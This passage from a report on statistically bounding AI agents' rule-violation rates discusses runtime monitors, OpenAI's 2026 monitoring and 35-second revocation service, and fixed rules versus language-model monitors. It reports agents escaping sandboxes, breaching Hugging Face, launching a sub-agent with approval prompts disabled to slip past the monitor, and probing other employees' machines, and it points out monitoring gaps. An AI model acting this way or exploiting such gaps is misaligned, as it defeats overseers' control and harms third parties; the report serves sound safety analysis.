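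| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | practically zero |

If 300 runs produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 1 per cent. At 50 runs a day, that rate would still mean a violation every two days on average. If one of the 300 runs breaks the rule, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. An operator who then changes the agent's instructions has to start counting again, because the earlier runs came from what is in effect a different agent.

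The operator can also use the limit to set the size of the next stage. After 300 clean supervised deployments, the operator might permit 30 unsupervised ones. Even at the upper limit of 1 per cent, those 30 would contain 0.3 violations on average. If they are also clean, the next stage can have 33 deployments at the same risk.

Runs are often less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends only on the task. The record then amounts to 30 trials, and the limit is close to 10 per cent. The runs also have to resemble the agent's future work. This is hard to guarantee, because agents may behave differently under test and an attacker can write a task unlike any in the record.

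The record contains only the violations that the monitor detected. If the monitor detects a share d of all violations, then after n runs with no detected violation, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(d × n). ContrAgent detected about 75 per cent of violations on recorded runs. At that share, 300 clean runs give an upper limit of about 1.3 per cent.

### Three hundred runs without a deployment

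An agent that never deploys cannot break Rule A. If it spends 300 runs editing files and running tests, its clean record is no evidence that it would test before deploying. The n in the formula must therefore count only the occasions when the agent could have broken the rule. If only 12 of the 300 runs include a deployment, one in each, n is 12 and the limit is 22 per cent.

Copilot can count these occasions with a second trigger:

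```haskell
spec = do
  trigger "untested_deploy" (deploy && not ok) []
  trigger "any_deploy"      deploy             []
```

The operator's function for `any_deploy` adds one to a counter. A dashboard can then display "0 violations in 12 deployments" instead of "0 violations in 300 runs".

Those 12 deployments may all have been easy cases. An agent that deploys correctly when the tests pass at the first attempt may still skip them when they keep failing and the user is in a hurry. The operator can create such situations on purpose. Kekatos and colleagues draw 400 scenarios for each of their domains from mission templates. The scenarios differ in when an authorisation arrives relative to its deadline and where the forbidden step comes in the sequence, among other things. If an agent got through 400 such scenarios without a failure, the limit on its failure rate would be 0.75 per cent. That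 limit applies to the generated scenarios, and the rate in real work depends on how often such situations arise there.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

A test that runs for T hours without a failure gives an upper limit of about 3/T on the failure rate per hour. Confirming aviation's rate of one failure per billion hours would therefore take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years.

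Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a possible way round it, having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. The calculated failure rate of the combined system can be extremely low, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that confirming this independence by experiment would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

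Software agents are easier to run in parallel than aircraft, but ten thousand copies would still have to run for 34 years, and any update to the model would restart the count.

Most agents don't need such a low rate. A shop whose agent handles 10,000 refunds a month could reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 in three months, which may be enough for refunds below 50 euros. If a bad deployment could shut down a hospital's patient records, no practical number of clean runs would be enough. The operator would have to rely on evidence for the five premises, limit the damage a deployment can do, or keep having a person approve each deployment.

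### How OpenAI linked permission to monitoring in 2026

OpenAI's monitors are mostly classifiers and other language models. They don't check behavior against a formal specification, so they are not runtime monitors in this report's sense, and they have no fixed limit on memory or time. But the company uses them for the same kind of decision.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March 2026, OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended. Before July, OpenAI introduced a monitor for the long-running model that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI then restored limited internal access to the model and, several weeks later, had observed no serious circumvention of the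 safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of sessions, the rates of false alarms and missed violations, or the cost, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper limit on the violation rate from those weeks.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI disclosed in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The two periods together can last an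 hour, about as long as the long-running model took to find the hole in its sandbox.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover only training, not deployment. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they ask for live monitoring that misses few unwanted actions and for transcripts that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

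OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four layers of monitoring. As NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains, light classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. A language model then reviews suspicious cases, and an investigating agent examines the ones it flags. For some traffic, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers did not flag.

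That random sample could yield an error rate. If the reviewer found nothing wrong in 5,000 randomly chosen items, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.06 per cent on the share of missed cases among all unflagged items. The limit would apply only to misbehaviour that the reviewer can recognise.

The press has reported detection times for two incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through its new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September, the monitors flagged a real escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These results are encouraging for the fifth premise,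 but two detected incidents are not enough to tell how many others the system would miss. Diario TI also points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

Revocation became faster in November with a central service that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

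1. A researcher's job receives an identification number. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
3. A monitoring system can have the permission withdrawn, after which the job receives no more output.
4. If Control Room itself is unavailable, the job receives no output either.

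The 35 seconds arise because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each request anew. An agent that takes 3.75 seconds per step, the speed *SAFETY SENTRY* measured for GPT-5.5, could complete about nine more steps in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the research process around the model may keep running after the job loses its permission. A script the agent had already started could therefore presumably finish. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has stopped jobs, how many of those stops followed false alerts, or any independent test results.

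The most recent account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes granting permission to whole models in stages. A model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, then shifts toward the model's alignment and system-level controls as access widens. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

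### Can fixed rules cover an open-ended agent?

In its account of the long-running model, OpenAI gives a reason not to rely on rules. Each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI concludes that monitoring single actions is no longer enough, and that a monitor must also assess where the sequence is leading.

Part of this objection applies only to rules about single actions. Rule A depends on the order of several events, and Kekatos and colleagues use rules about history because a single tool call rarely breaks a policy. But whoever writes such a rule has to describe the forbidden sequence in advance, and a persistent agent may find one that nobody described. In one of OpenAI's reruns, after many of the model's own search commands had hung, it tried something that few people would have thought to write a rule against. It issued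 a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it could run.

Adding a rule after every incident does not fully answer the objection either. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Past incidents are evidence for the first premise, but they cannot show that the next incident will resemble them.

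Defenders of fixed rules reply that the rules need to cover only irreversible actions. An agent can pay, publish, delete or deploy only through the tools and connections that the operator provides, so a rule on those works without anyone having to predict the agent's plan. Kekatos and colleagues take a similar view of purchased models, since engineers can control a model's interface with other systems even when they cannot retrain it. For example, a network filter that allowed outgoing connections only to Slack would have stopped the GitHub post, whatever led the model to write it, as long as the model could not bypass the filter.

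This reply is convincing for a customer-service agent with a dozen structured tools, but less so for an agent with a shell, which can reach everything its account can reach. Reversible actions can also add up to serious harm or weaken later checks. OpenAI's model once started a second coding agent with a flag that switches off approval prompts. Starting a program is easy to reverse, but if the second agent's calls don't pass through the wrapper, the monitor misses everything it does. In another rerun, the model logged into its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines. Even if an agent changes nothing on such machines, nobody can undo the disclosure of what it reads there.

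Both kinds of monitor can therefore be useful if they have different powers. Fixed rules can determine whether an irreversible call goes ahead, while a language model reads the whole sequence and may pause the agent or revoke its permission, but may never approve a call that the rules forbid. If the language model misses something, the fixed rules still apply, and a false alarm interrupts the agent. Ferrando proposes a similar safeguard for monitors that use language models to help predict violations, in which the system discards unreliable predictions and returns to ordinary monitoring.
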